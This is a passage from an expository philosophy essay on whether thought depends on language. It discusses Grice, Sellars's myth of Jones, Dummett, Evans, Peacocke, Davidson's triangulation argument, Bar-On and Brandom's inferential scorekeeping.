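The step from 2 to 3 works only if language is constitutive of the intentions. Children may need conversation to learn about other people's beliefs, but that would be only a causal requirement. Eating is also a causal requirement for playing chess, yet we can explain chess without mentioning food. If the requirement is only causal, Grice might have trouble explaining how language began, but his account of what speakers mean could still be correct.

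A defender of Grice may extend Moore's point about small children and reply that language could have started with simpler intentions. Two strangers without a common language might find a tree lying across a path. One lifts an end slightly, looks at the other man and waits. He wants the other man to take the far end, and makes this clear by starting to act where he can be seen. He need not have any intention about the other man's beliefs. Richter reports Mikel Burley's distinction between displaying an intention and voluntarily revealing it. A cat stalking a bird can only display its intention, but the man with the tree reveals his. If the two men clear many paths together, a slight upward movement of the hands may be enough to get the other to lift, and so become a sign.

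This reply relies on Taylor's own belief that people can see each other's purposes in what they do. In *Joint action and the expression of shared intentions*, Bowden (2017) extends Taylor's account to people acting together, and argues that they grasp, shape and clarify their shared intentions as the action unfolds. The two men may not settle where to put the tree until one starts to pull it towards the ditch. So an instrumentalist can accept that the first communicative intentions were expressed in action, as long as those intentions did not depend on signs that already had meaning.

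If signs like these made more complicated intentions possible, and those made richer signs possible, an account of how language developed need not be circular. But Grice also wanted to say what it is to mean something. If language partly constitutes the full intentions in his analysis, using them to analyse what adults mean is circular, however language began. His defenders must either deny that language partly constitutes these intentions or give a simpler analysis that covers statements as well as requests. The second option is hard because someone who whistles to make her neighbour turn back has not thereby told him that the bridge is down.

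## Thinking modelled on speaking: Sellars and Dummett

Grice explained what words mean through what speakers think and intend. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars and the British philosopher Michael Dummett instead explained thinking through speech. Sellars still agreed with the instrumentalists that thoughts cause utterances, and denied only that we must understand thoughts before we can understand speech.

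### The story of Jones

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars imagines a prehistoric community whose language describes only public objects and public behaviour. He calls the language Rylean after Gilbert Ryle, who analysed talk about minds as talk about what people do and would do. Its speakers can use "not", "all" and "if", and can say how someone would behave in other circumstances. Sellars then adds ways to talk about meaning, so they can say that an utterance is true or that the German word "rot" means red, but they still have no word for thoughts.

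These people notice that they often act intelligently in silence. Suppose a hunter says aloud while digging a pit, "The deer come this way at dusk, so it should go here." The next day he digs another just as cleverly without a word. A genius called Jones explains this by supposing that something like speech went on inside the hunter on both days, and that speaking aloud is only the last stage of a process that begins with these inner episodes. On Jones's theory, when a hungry man says "Here is an edible object" and eats it, he eats because of the inner episode, not the utterance.

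Jones limits the comparison with speech. The inner episodes make no sound and involve no hidden tongue. But like utterances, they are about things and mean that something is so. Sellars compares them to the molecules physicists posited to explain the behaviour of gases.

Jones calls the episodes thoughts and teaches the others his theory. At first, Dick has to work out what he is thinking from his own behaviour, as Tom does. Jones then applauds when Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain" and Dick's behaviour supports this, and frowns when it does not. Eventually Dick can report his thoughts fairly reliably without observing his behaviour. In *Thought, consciousness, and the given*, Rosenthal (2025) compares this with the history of genes, which biologists first posited to explain inheritance and could later see under a microscope.

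Tripodi, in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*, recasts the story as a conditional: if people with certain resources learned a certain theory and were trained in a certain way, they would acquire a certain concept.

1. People could describe behaviour and say what utterances mean without having the concept of a thought.
2. They could then explain intelligent silence by positing inner episodes with meanings like those of utterances.
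3. They could learn to report these episodes in themselves without relying on evidence.
4. People who had done all this would have our concept of a thought.
5. So we can understand what a thought is through what an utterance is.

*Is Sellars's Rylean Hypothesis Plausible?*, by Triplett and deVries, is a dialogue about whether such a community is credible. One might doubt that people could talk to each other for long without noticing that some of them lie, and so without distinguishing what a person says from what she believes. Sellars could reply that noticing lies is just the sort of thing that would make them want Jones's theory. A follower of Grice has a stronger objection to the first step. If an utterance means what its speaker intends to get across, people who can say what utterances mean are already talking about intentions.

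The fourth step is more plausible. As Rosenthal points out, we describe a thought with words that could express it, as in "I think that it's raining". We would expect this if we had modelled the concept of thought on speech.

Even if the argument works, it describes only one way of acquiring the concept. Sellars rejects the common view that we learn what thoughts are by being conscious of our own. He argues that we can't get a concept by noticing things of a certain kind, because noticing that they are of that kind already requires the concept. Rosenthal adds that if I had learned about thoughts only from my own case, I would have no reason to count whatever explains your behaviour as the same sort of thing. He also says that, without independent support, calling the concept innate is just a colourful way of having no explanation. That seems too dismissive, since natural selection might explain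 an innate concept as it explains other innate abilities.

### The order of knowing and the order of causes

Rosenthal explains Sellars's position with Aristotle's distinction between how things are in themselves and how we come to know them. We know about tables before we know about the subatomic particles they consist of. Similarly, thoughts come first in the order of causes, because people speak as a result of thinking, but speech comes first in the order of knowing, because we understand what thoughts are by comparing them with utterances.

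This allows Sellars to accept that speech expresses thought without accepting instrumentalism. He warns against understanding expression "on the model of the use of an instrument". People do sometimes choose words to achieve an end, but he denies that speech in general is related to thought as a voluntary movement is to an intention. He also denies that explaining what caused an utterance explains what it means. My thought that it is raining may cause me to say so, yet we may still have to understand the thought's content through the meaning of the sentence.

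However, the story supports only the claim that speech has priority over thought in explanation, and expressivists also need the claim that language is constitutive of thought. Thoughts may depend on speech no more than gases depend on the colliding balls that physicists used as a model for them. Sellars says that his story is "perfectly compatible" with the idea that people acquire the ability to think by learning to speak, but this compatibility doesn't give us a reason to accept the idea.

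### Chisholm's objection

Sellars discussed these questions with another American philosopher, Roderick Chisholm, in letters they published in 1958. They used "intentionality" for the way thoughts and words are about things. Rosenthal reports that Chisholm thought thoughts would be about things even without language, but that if thoughts were not about things, nothing else would be either. Chisholm still held this view in 1984 in *The Primacy of the Intentional*, which says that the German word "Pferd" refers to horses insofar as people use it to express thoughts about horses.

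Sellars can accept that nobody would talk about horses without thinking about them. He rejects only Chisholm's explanation of what it is for the word "horse" to be about horses. On his view, to say what "Pferd" means is to say that it does the same job in German as "horse" does in English. In his example, when I say that "Es regnet" means it is raining, I imply that Germans utter it in much the same circumstances, and with much the same effects, as we utter "It is raining". But he insists that my statement isn't just shorthand for facts about causes and effects.

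A parrot that squawks "Pferd" doesn't refer to horses. Chisholm would say this is because it isn't expressing a thought about horses. Sellars would say it is because the parrot doesn't do anything else with the word, such as inferring that the thing is an animal or going to fetch a saddle. Both explanations fit, so such examples can't settle whether thought explains language or language explains thought.

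Chisholm also objected that if Jones's contemporaries reflected a little, they would see that their statements about meaning entail statements about thoughts. Rosenthal replies that this is true once people have Jones's theory, since the theory says that utterances express thoughts. We have all absorbed the theory, so the entailment seems obvious to us. This explains how Chisholm could find the entailment obvious even if Sellars were right, but it doesn't give Chisholm a reason to agree with Sellars.

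Searle went further than Chisholm and held that we must define what speakers mean in terms of mental states. Rosenthal accuses him of confusing what thoughts are with how we know about them. Searle's conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that thoughts cause speech, but it might still be true if Grice was right that nobody tells anyone anything without certain intentions. To answer Grice, Sellars needed an account of meaningful speech that doesn't start with an intention to affect a hearer.

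### Thinking out loud and learning the rules

Sellars modelled thinking on speaking in "Language as Thought and as Communication" (1969). Suppose a woman alone in her kitchen smells the milk and says "This has gone off." She isn't trying to inform anyone. Then her husband comes in, and she says it again to stop him drinking the milk. Grice's analysis fits only the second utterance. Sellars calls the first "thinking out loud", and argues that philosophers who treat all speech as communication overlook it. If people always spoke for a purpose, they would have to think of the purpose before they spoke, and it would be hopeless to explain thinking through speech.

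Sellars developed this idea in *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974). On the simplified view he constructs, the primary sense of having the thought that it is raining is saying, candidly, "It is raining." In a secondary sense, it is being just about to say so when something prevents it. Sellars compares this to a switch that gets into a child's "wiring diagram" when he learns to keep his thoughts to himself. This account is plausible for someone who bites her tongue, but it fits the shopper who had a thought about her friend less well, because for some time she was not about to say any sentence that would have expressed it.

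Sellars also needed to explain how children learn to think out loud. Saying that they learn the rules for using words leads to a problem, because to obey the rule "Say 'red' when you see something red", a child would have to recognise that something was red. She would already need the concept she was supposed to get by learning the word.

Sellars solves this by distinguishing rules about what people ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. A clock ought to chime on the quarter hour, and its owner follows a rule when she keeps it in working order, but the clock itself follows no rule. Similarly, children ought to respond to red things by saying "red", and their parents, who know this, correct them until they do. The children meet this standard before they understand it. They start to follow rules themselves, and to teach other children, only once they can talk about what people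 ought to say.

Waggish's *Sellars on Following a Rule* reproduces a passage in which Sellars calls what the children do at first "pattern-governed" behaviour. It shows a pattern because training has reinforced what fits the pattern and discouraged what does not, not because the children intend to produce it. If this is how children learn their first words, they need not test hypotheses about them, as Fodor thought they must. But the parents can already speak, so Sellars still has to explain how the first speakers learned without anyone to teach them. He compared the child's behaviour to the dances of bees, which evolved their patterns without a teacher. The comparison shows that patterns don't need a trainer, but it doesn't explain how people first became able to correct each other for breaking them.

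Another question is when the child begins to mean anything. Taylor's rats learned to go through the door with a triangle, but they did not describe it by doing so. Sellars answers that a child must learn three kinds of pattern, those leading from what she perceives to what she says, from one thing she says to another, and from what she says to what she does. A two-year-old who says "hot", then "no touch", and then pulls back her hand has begun to learn all three. Sellars can therefore allow meaning to develop gradually, which Taylor found difficult. But an instrumentalist could say that the child already believed that the stove would hurt her and has merely learned to put this into words. Sellars has described how she might come to think in words, but has not shown that she couldn't think before.

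### Dummett on judgment as inward assertion

Dummett gives a more direct argument in *Frege: Philosophy of Language* (1973), concluding that judgment is "the interiorization of the external act of assertion". He begins with conventional gestures. We can explain a wave of greeting as expressing pleasure at seeing someone, because people can also show this pleasure without any convention, for example by smiling.

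1. We can explain a conventional act as the expression of a mental state, without circularity, only if there is also a non-conventional way to express that state.
2. Asserting something is a conventional act.
3. There is no non-conventional way to express a judgment.
4. So we can't explain assertion as the expression of judgment.
5. So we must explain judgment as assertion that we make inwardly.

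The third step is doubtful. Someone who judges that the front door is locked may go round to the back, and this seems to show her judgment without relying on any convention. Dummett could reply that she might also go round because the door was stuck or she wanted to see the garden. But a smile can also have several explanations, and he allows that smiles express pleasure.

The last step does not follow from the fourth either. If we can't explain assertion through judgment, we may need each to explain the other, as neither-first philosophers think. Dummett suggested that we can explain assertion without appealing to belief by describing the conventions under which people make and challenge assertions, much as we describe the rules of a game. But people can follow these conventions while lying, so an account of inward assertion must explain why nobody can lie to herself merely by silently saying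 something she takes to be false.

Another of Dummett's reasons for starting with language was his view that thoughts, unlike sensations, are wholly communicable. I can't give you my toothache, but I can tell you exactly what I think about the door, and you can then think the same. He concluded that we should study thought by studying the language that conveys it. An instrumentalist can accept the premise but argue that we can convey our thoughts completely because our words get their meaning from them.

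In *Origins of Analytical Philosophy* (1993), Dummett defined analytical philosophy by this order of explanation. On his definition, analytical philosophers believe that we can explain thought philosophically by explaining language, and that we can't fully explain it any other way. He accepted the surprising consequence that his former Oxford colleague Gareth Evans was not an analytical philosopher.

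### How Evans and Peacocke explain concepts without words

Evans's posthumous *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) explains some thoughts without mentioning language. Suppose I see a cup on the table and think that it is chipped. To have this thought, Evans says, I must know which cup I am thinking about. I know this because I can see the cup, keep track of it if someone moves it, and tell where it is in relation to me. Knowing where it is partly consists in being ready to act, for example by reaching to the left. I don't need the words "that cup" for any of this. Evans used such thoughts to explain how we understand "this" and "here", since a hearer must know which cup I mean to understand me.

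Evans also required thoughts to have a structure. If I can think that the cup is chipped and that the plate is blue, I must also be able to think that the cup is blue. On his account, each thought uses several abilities, such as the ability to think of the cup and the ability to think of things as blue. I can combine these abilities in new ways, so he didn't need to suppose that the thought consists of inner words.

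If Evans is right about the cup, Dummett was wrong to think that every thought has to be explained through language. But Evans's point applies only to thoughts about things we perceive or can find, not to thoughts about a promise or next winter. It also doesn't follow that a creature without language could have thoughts about the cup, since perhaps only speakers can combine their abilities as freely as Evans requires.

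Christopher Peacocke replied to Dummett more generally in "Concepts Without Words" (1997), arguing that we can explain what it is to have a concept without appealing to language. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), he had proposed that we explain a concept by saying what someone must do to have it. To have the concept of *and*, for example, a thinker must find certain inferences compelling without further reason. If she believes that it is raining and that it is cold, she must be ready to conclude that it is raining and cold, and to infer either part from that conclusion. To have the concept of *red*, she must be ready to judge that something is red when it looks red to her in normal conditions.

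Peacocke's account helps with concepts such as "and" and "if", which the causal theories of content could not easily explain. Peacocke can say that the concept of *and* is the one that makes its basic inferences always lead from truths to truths. A thinker who gets confused in a long argument is then mistaken by the standard of her own concept. Sellars also explains concepts partly through inferences, but he describes patterns in speech, whereas Peacocke describes transitions between judgments.

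Peacocke's account gives instrumentalists a way to explain even abstract concepts without language, but it doesn't prove that any wordless creature has them, because perhaps only speakers can meet his conditions. A follower of Dummett might ask what distinguishes a wordless creature that believes two things from one that believes their conjunction. A speaker can show the difference by uttering two sentences separately or joining them with "and". Without words, the difference would have to appear in how the creature reasons. If it learned that food was never in both of two boxes, and stopped searching the second after finding food in the first, it might be treating the two possibilities as a single thought that it could reject. But it might have learned only that finding food in one box is a sign that the other is empty.

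## Davidson's argument that believers must be speakers

A follower of Dummett might doubt whether a wordless creature can have the concept of *and*. Donald Davidson went further and denied that such a creature has any beliefs at all. In "Indeterminism and Antirealism", he claims that if we did not communicate with others, we would have no basis for the idea of being wrong in what we say or think. He had already argued for this conclusion in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982).

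1. A creature can have one belief only if it has many others that fit together with it.
2. A creature that has beliefs must have the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, it must grasp the difference between a true belief and a false one.
4. Only a creature that interprets the speech of others can grasp this difference.
5. So only a creature that interprets the speech of others has beliefs.

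The conclusion also covers desires, hopes and intentions, since we can't even wonder whether a gun is loaded without believing, for example, that a gun is a weapon. But it doesn't imply that thinking is silent speech. In *Pensamento e Fala*, the Portuguese translation of the 1975 paper, Davidson (2013) allows for thoughts that we can't find words for, and even thoughts that no words express, so the shopper who struggled to say what she thought about her friend is no counterexample. He also gives understanding speech priority over producing it. He thinks a speaker must be able to interpret others, but does not try to prove that an interpreter must be able to speak.

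### The dog and the oak tree

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm imagined a dog chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm held that anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and would almost surely be right.

Davidson accepts that we can explain and sometimes predict what dogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and that this method is justified because we have no practical alternative. He denies only that dogs must therefore have beliefs. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain a missile's path by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes that turning left will help. This might be the best explanation he has, but it would be false. The missile turns as it does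 because its builders had such desires and beliefs.

The missile example shows that a useful explanation can be false, but it doesn't show that our explanation of the dog is false. We can replace the explanation of the missile with a better one, and Davidson admits that we often can't do this for animals. So he needs a reason to think that dogs lack something that belief requires.

Davidson begins with the difficulty of saying what the dog believes. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, but it is hard to make sense of asking which the dog believes. We might say only that there is a tree the dog believes the cat went up, and leave open how the dog thinks of it. He replies that the dog must still think of it in some way. To think of it as a tree, the dog would need many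 general beliefs, for example that trees grow, need water, have leaves or needles, and burn.

This seems too demanding. A small child who doesn't know that trees need water can still believe that a cat is up a tree. Since Davidson says there is no fixed list of required beliefs, a dog might need only a few about what cats do and where they go. How a dog thinks of something can also affect what it does. If a dog growls at its owner in a mask and wags its tail when he takes the mask off, we can say that the dog thought the man in the mask was a threat, but not that it thought its owner was, although they are the same man. We only have to choose descriptions that reflect differences in what the dog does.

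*Animals, thoughts and concepts*, which examines arguments inspired by Davidson, also defends a middle position, on which animals can have simple thoughts. It still treats the points about descriptions, concepts and webs of belief as valuable for showing how far thought requires language. Davidson concedes that these points suggest only that there "probably can't be much thought without language".

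Davidson could reply that the dog merely tells a masked face from a familiar one. In "The Emergence of Thought", he writes that mice are very good at telling cats from trees, lions and snakes, but this does not give them the concept of a cat. To have that concept, a creature must be able to make sense of the idea of mistaking something else for a cat. This reply already relies on premise 2.

### Surprise and the concept of belief

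The argument depends most on premise 2. Without it, the other premises would show only that creatures without language cannot think about beliefs, and Malcolm already accepted something close to that. He distinguished believing that the cat went up the oak, which a dog can do, from having the thought that it did, which involves being aware of one's own awareness and requires language.

To support premise 2, Davidson considers what happens when we are surprised. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, but I empty the pocket and find none. I can be surprised that the coin is missing only if I believed it was there, whereas a loud bang could startle me whatever I believed. Davidson says I must also be aware of the contrast between my earlier belief and what I believe now, and so come to believe that the earlier one was false. Just having the belief and then losing it isn't enough. He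 then claims that nobody can have any beliefs without having enough of them, and that anyone who has enough must be open to surprises of this kind. A believer must therefore have some beliefs about beliefs, though Davidson doesn't mean that we think about our beliefs all the time.

But surprise may not require a belief about a belief. When I find my pocket empty, I may just think about the coin, "It should be here," and start searching the floor. Similarly, a dog that noses around its empty bowl at dinnertime is more than startled, since its search depends on what it expected to find. If this counts as surprise, a creature can be surprised without having the concept of belief. If it doesn't, we need a reason to think that every believer must be capable of the more reflective kind of surprise, and Davidson does little more than assert this.

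The premise also has an awkward consequence. If children acquire the concept of belief only at around four, when they start to pass the standard false-belief tests, then a three-year-old who says that her shoes are under the bed doesn't believe that they are.

Davidson could reply that the child has the concept in some weaker form. *Davidson’s Master Argument* distinguishes a robust concept of belief from a more deflationary one, which might amount to little more than grasping that things can be other than one takes them to be. With the deflationary concept, premise 2 is much more plausible, since the child shows this grasp when she finds nothing under the bed and tries the cupboard. But the dog might show it too, by giving up on the oak and sniffing for the trail, so premise 4 becomes doubtful. With the robust concept, premise 4 is more plausible but premise 2 is less so, and the argument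 works only if both are true of the same concept.

A better defence of premise 2 is that a belief must be right or wrong for the creature that has it, not only for an observer. A missile that follows a decoy flare has gone wrong by its designers' standards, but it has no standards of its own. The dog, however, wants the cat and won't get it by barking at the oak. A creature may also be able to fall short of a standard without grasping it. In Sellars's account of learning, children ought to say "red" in response to red things even before they understand that they ought to.

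Tyler Burge rejects the requirement even more firmly. In *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought*, Bar-On (2019) reports that Burge thinks even arthropods, such as insects and spiders, represent an objective world in perception, but that he does not think such representations are enough for thoughts with the structure of a sentence. If Burge is right, a creature can represent things correctly or incorrectly without the idea of being wrong, but it does not follow that a spider has beliefs. *Animals, thoughts and concepts* seems right to call the step from belief to the concept of belief uncompelling, and *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) seems right to find Davidson's defence of it too compressed to be convincing.

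### Triangulation

Premise 3 is the least controversial, because beliefs are states that can be true or false. One could object that a child might think of a belief simply as whatever makes people look in one place rather than another. She could then predict that her brother will look for the cake in the tin, where he last saw it, without considering whether he is right. But if she has moved the cake and still expects him to look in the tin, it is natural to say that she knows he is wrong.

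Premise 4 needs more support. Davidson argues that communicating in a language is enough for grasping the difference between true and false beliefs. If you say that the cat is in the oak and I disagree, I must take you to be talking about the same cat and the same tree, and think that we can't both be right. But he also needs to show that nothing else would be enough, and he confesses he doesn't know how.

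Davidson offers an analogy instead. If I could not move, I could tell an object's direction but often not its distance. If I can move, I can take its direction from two places and find where the lines cross. He thinks we acquire the idea of an objective world by another sort of triangulation, which requires two creatures who communicate through language.

In "The Second Person", Davidson also uses triangulation to explain what thoughts are about. Suppose a dog has learned to salivate when a bell rings. We say it responds to the bell, but we could equally say it responds to the vibrating air near its ears or to the activity of its nerves, since either would make it salivate without the bell. Davidson picks the bell because we, like the dog, find its ringings similar, and we also find the dog's responses similar. One line runs from the dog towards the cause of its response, another runs from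 us, and they meet at the bell. He claims that without a second creature, the question of what the dog is responding to would have no answer, so triangulation is more than a way of finding the answer.

Triangulation also makes room for error. If two creatures usually react to the same things, each can learn to expect a thing when it sees the other react, and sometimes the thing isn't there. But Davidson doesn't think this is enough for thought. Certain monkeys give different calls for snakes, eagles and lions, and other monkeys respond by climbing, running or hiding, yet he denies that any of these monkeys have beliefs. To think of a table as a table, he argues, I must know that someone else has the same object in mind, and we can know this about each other only if we communicate. We need not speak the same language, since if you spoke only Sherpa and I spoke only English, we could still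 learn to understand each other.

The analogy with finding distances does not clearly support this, because a surveyor can take measurements from two positions by himself. When a dog runs to the same bell from the kitchen and from the garden, the vibrations at its ears differ, but the bell is common to both cases. Perhaps the dog's own movements are enough to make the bell the thing it is responding to. Davidson would ask what makes the dog's responses similar, and answer that someone else finds them similar. But we can ask the same question about that person's responses, and Davidson admits that his answer only postpones the problem.

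Montminy, in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, argues that triangulation with a second creature doesn't settle whether a thought is about a distant object or a nearby pattern of stimulation. He also argues that, at best, Davidson's reasons show that a thinker must be able to triangulate, not that it must already have done so. Davidson denies that someone who had never communicated could have a language, but if the ability is enough, a person who grew up alone on an island could still have thoughts. Requiring only the ability would be closer to the expressivist's claim about the possibility of expression.

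It is also unclear how a difference in reactions becomes an error. If one monkey flees from a shadow and another does not, the difference doesn't show that either is wrong. Lynch (2017), in *Triangular Normativity*, reports McDowell's objection that Davidson's causal account cannot explain the norms that belief involves, and points out that McDowell never considers whether triangulation could help. Davidson says that agreement doesn't define truth but makes it possible for the concept to apply. Even so, the monkeys would have to treat the difference as a sign that one of them was wrong, and triangulation doesn't explain how they could do that. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* similarly doubts that triangulation determines what thoughts are about and that the concept of objectivity requires communication in language.

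A story by Donald Weiss challenges premise 4 more directly. Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet, hatches on Earth and grows up without language or company. He heats an unfamiliar metal and finds that he can't hammer it into shape. He tries again more slowly, with the same result, and paces about. Then he sits still for fifteen minutes, leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson complains that Weiss's description begs the question, but agrees that if Arthur was surprised, he had beliefs and thought about them. So Davidson must deny that Arthur was surprised, and it is hard to see what more Arthur could have done to show it. Premise 4 says that no such animal is possible, so Davidson can't defend it just by saying that no real animal behaves like this, which is a claim for experiments to test.

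### Why Davidson does not put language first

Davidson argues that belief requires language, but he also holds that speech depends on thought, so he doesn't infer that language explains belief. To say "The candle is out" in English, a speaker must intend to utter words that are true only if a certain candle is out, and must believe that the words they utter meet that condition. Davidson concludes that neither language nor thought can be fully explained in terms of the other, and that neither has conceptual priority.

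His account of interpretation gives a further reason. Suppose a traveller hears a stranger utter the same sentence whenever it starts to rain, and can tell that he thinks the sentence is true. If she knew either what he believed or what the sentence meant, she could work out the other. Since she knows neither, she must work out both together. Davidson compares this to working out from people's choices both what they want and how likely they think various outcomes are.

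An instrumentalist can accept that interpreters are in this position, because it concerns how we find out what people think. It would show that thought depends on language only if a belief had to be something an interpreter could identify through speech. Diana Couto proposes a more modest reading, on which Davidson meant to show only that we could never confirm that creatures without language think, not that they don't. That claim would be easier to defend, but the reading is hard to reconcile with "The Emergence of Thought", in which Davidson says outright that dogs do not have beliefs.

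### Expressive behaviour between reaction and speech

Davidson's view also makes it hard to understand how thinking began. He thinks beliefs, desires and intentions must all emerge together, and that we have no adequate vocabulary for a half-formed mind. Bar-On calls this "continuity skepticism" and tries to describe what such a mind could be like. She doesn't want to return to Grice's view that creatures have very complicated thoughts before they have any language, because the origin of those thoughts would then be as puzzling as the origin of language.

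Bar-On starts from behaviour such as yelps, alarm calls, bared teeth and play bows. When a dog cowers before another dog, it shows that it is afraid, how much, of which dog, and what it is likely to do next. A meerkat on guard calls when it spots a predator and keeps watching it, so the others can see where the danger is. According to Bar-On, this behaviour does more than a symptom such as a rash, because its natural function is to show an animal's state of mind to others and move them to act. But the animal doesn't need to intend anyone to recognise its intentions, and a yelp has no parts that the animal could recombine to say something else. She compares the states behind such behaviour to fear of a dog or anger at a rival, which are directed at things but don't have the structure of a sentence.

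Animals that respond to each other's expressive behaviour would fall between animals that merely react and speakers who can disagree in words. One animal can perceive what another is afraid of and anticipate what it will do. Bar-On suggests that this may allow it to notice a difference between its own view of a situation and the other's. If so, premise 4 is doubtful, since the animal would have the beginnings of the contrast that Davidson says only language can supply. But she gives little support for this. A meerkat that hears the alarm, sees no predator and goes back to digging may have noticed that the sentry was wrong, or it may just have found nothing to run from.

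Bar-On accepts thought without language but doesn't fully side with the instrumentalist. She proposes that an animal without language can think only what it could communicate, even if it keeps some thoughts to itself. This preserves the expressivist's link between thought and possible expression, but allows the expression to be nonverbal, such as a growl. She leaves the defence of this link for another occasion. She accepts that the processes behind animals' navigation and tool use may be more complex than anything they can convey, but suggests that these may be more like the processes involved in riding a bicycle than like thoughts that go through one's mind.

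It is not obvious what Bar-On should say about Malcolm's dog. If the dog's barking expresses only excitement directed at the cat, that excitement is neither true nor false, and Davidson can accept that the dog has it without giving up his conclusion. If the barking expresses a state that can be mistaken about where the cat is, that state is very close to the belief Malcolm attributed to the dog.

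## Brandom's account of asserting and believing as interdependent

Davidson denied that Malcolm's dog had beliefs because he thought that a believer must have the concept of belief. Brandom also thinks that only language users have beliefs in the full sense, but he requires believers to be able to give reasons and hold one another to what they say. The dog may be wrong that the cat is in the oak, but nobody can ask it why it thinks so or point out what else it would have to accept. A small child can argue with her brother in this way before she has any words for beliefs or reasons, so Brandom's requirement demands less reflection than Davidson's.

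### From a feeling made visible to a practice made explicit

Herder's expressivism starts from a feeling that comes out as a gesture, whereas Brandom's starts from something people can do and asks what it takes for them to be able to say it. For Brandom, to make something explicit is to put it in a form that can "serve as and stand in need of reasons". "My tooth hurts" is in this form, unlike a groan, because it gives me a reason to ring the dentist, and the dentist can ask which tooth it is and doubt my answer.

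Many philosophers start with what a sentence says, for instance by giving its truth conditions, and then explain how people use it. Brandom works in the opposite order, starting with which inferences people treat in practice as good or bad and then explaining truth as what good inferences preserve. MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, traces this starting point partly to Brandom's view that we should explain meaning through use, since inferring is something people do. On this account, a claim's meaning is its inferential role, which consists of what it follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out.

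### The parrot that says "red"

In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees red things. Both sort things by colour, but a thermostat also sorts temperatures, and iron sorts its surroundings by rusting in some and not in others. Following Sellars, Brandom explains the difference between the person and the parrot by saying that the person, unlike the parrot, treats "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", implying "That's coloured" and ruling out "That's green". Saying that only the person is aware of the colour would not explain the difference.

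A community might treat a certain noise as the proper response to red things and scold anyone who makes it at green ones. Correcting mistakes in this way is not enough to make the noise a word. According to Brandom, people in the community apply the concept of red only if making the noise gives them reasons for other moves and can itself need a reason.

Brandom also imagines an infallible device that lights up whenever it is near something "gleeb". I could use it to find every gleeb thing in the house and still have no idea what I was saying about them. Conversely, someone who knows that AWOL soldiers are liable to arrest doesn't understand the term if she has no idea what makes a soldier AWOL. So to grasp a concept is to know both when to apply it and what follows from applying it. It follows that nobody could have only one concept, and that understanding comes in degrees, as a metallurgist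 understands "tellurium" better than most of us do.

On Brandom's account, seeing red things is relevant to the meaning of "red". In *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, Brandom (2007) calls the view that only inferences between sentences matter "hyperinferentialism", and he accepts it only for logical words such as "and". For other words, such as "red", he also counts the step from seeing a red thing to whatever follows from its being red, so the parrot has part of what is needed.

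An instrumentalist can agree that the parrot lacks a concept because it draws no conclusions, and still deny that drawing conclusions requires language. A dog that sees its lead and runs to the door goes from one state to another. On an account like Peacocke's, this step could count as an inference if it involved the right concepts, and it would be correct if it led from truths to truths. Brandom thinks correctness requires more than this, and he tries to explain what else it requires in his account of conversation.

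### Keeping score in a conversation

According to Brandom, someone who makes an assertion authorises others to use it as a premise and takes responsibility for showing, if necessary, that she is entitled to it. She undertakes a commitment, but she may not be entitled to it, for example if she says it will rain tomorrow without having any idea whether it will. Brandom calls two claims incompatible if commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other. In an interview with Marshall, he describes understanding a claim as being able to "keep score" on how it changes what speaker and audience are committed or entitled to.

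Suppose Nora and Tom have picked some orange mushrooms. Tom knows that chanterelles have blunt ridges under the cap and no true gills, but Nora does not. Tom keeps the following score.

1. Nora says that the mushrooms are chanterelles. Tom counts her as committed to this and to their being edible, since he thinks the second follows from the first. He also counts her as entitled to both, because she has picked mushrooms for years. He has not yet committed himself to anything.
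2. Tom says that in that case they can have them for supper. He is now committed to the mushrooms' being edible chanterelles, and his entitlement comes from Nora. If anyone challenged him, he would refer them to her.
3. Nora turns one over and says that it has thin gills. Tom adds this to her commitments. Because he takes it to be incompatible with her first claim, he now counts her as committed to both claims and entitled to neither. He has also lost his own entitlement to the plan for supper.
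4. Tom says that chanterelles have no gills, and Nora believes him. Until now she has counted herself as entitled to both of her claims, but now her score matches his.
5. Nora says that the mushrooms must be something else. Both of them cancel her commitments to their being chanterelles and to their being edible, and she is again entitled to say that the mushroom has gills. Neither of them is committed to the mushrooms' being poisonous, since many edible mushrooms have gills.

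There is no official score. After the third step, Nora and Tom disagreed about what she was entitled to, and someone who knew more about mushrooms might have corrected them both.

Brandom uses these notions to distinguish three kinds of inference. In the first, which resembles a deductive argument, anyone committed to something's being a chanterelle is also committed to its being a fungus. In the second, which resembles an inductive argument, the fact that a mushroom is orange and smells of apricots may entitle someone to call it a chanterelle without obliging her to. In the third, everything incompatible with the conclusion is also incompatible with the premise. Brandom connects this third kind with inferences that would still hold if things were different.

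People can be committed to things that have never occurred to them. Nora was committed to the mushrooms being edible even if she was only admiring them. It would be odd to say that we believe everything we are committed to, since anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would then believe every theorem. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), his main work, Brandom allows two senses of "belief", one for what a person would acknowledge and one for what follows from it.

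### What the word "if" adds

At the third step Tom treated two claims as incompatible, and at the fourth he said that they were. Brandom thinks that words such as "if", "not" and "all" exist to let speakers say such things. Without any logical words, Tom could have thrown the mushrooms away but could not have said that the claims were incompatible. In Brandom's example, anyone who calls Leo a lion is committed to Leo's being a mammal. Speakers with no word for "if" could accept this inference by drawing it and objecting when others refused to. Once they have the word, they can say "If Leo is a lion, then Leo is a mammal", and others can disagree or ask for a reason.

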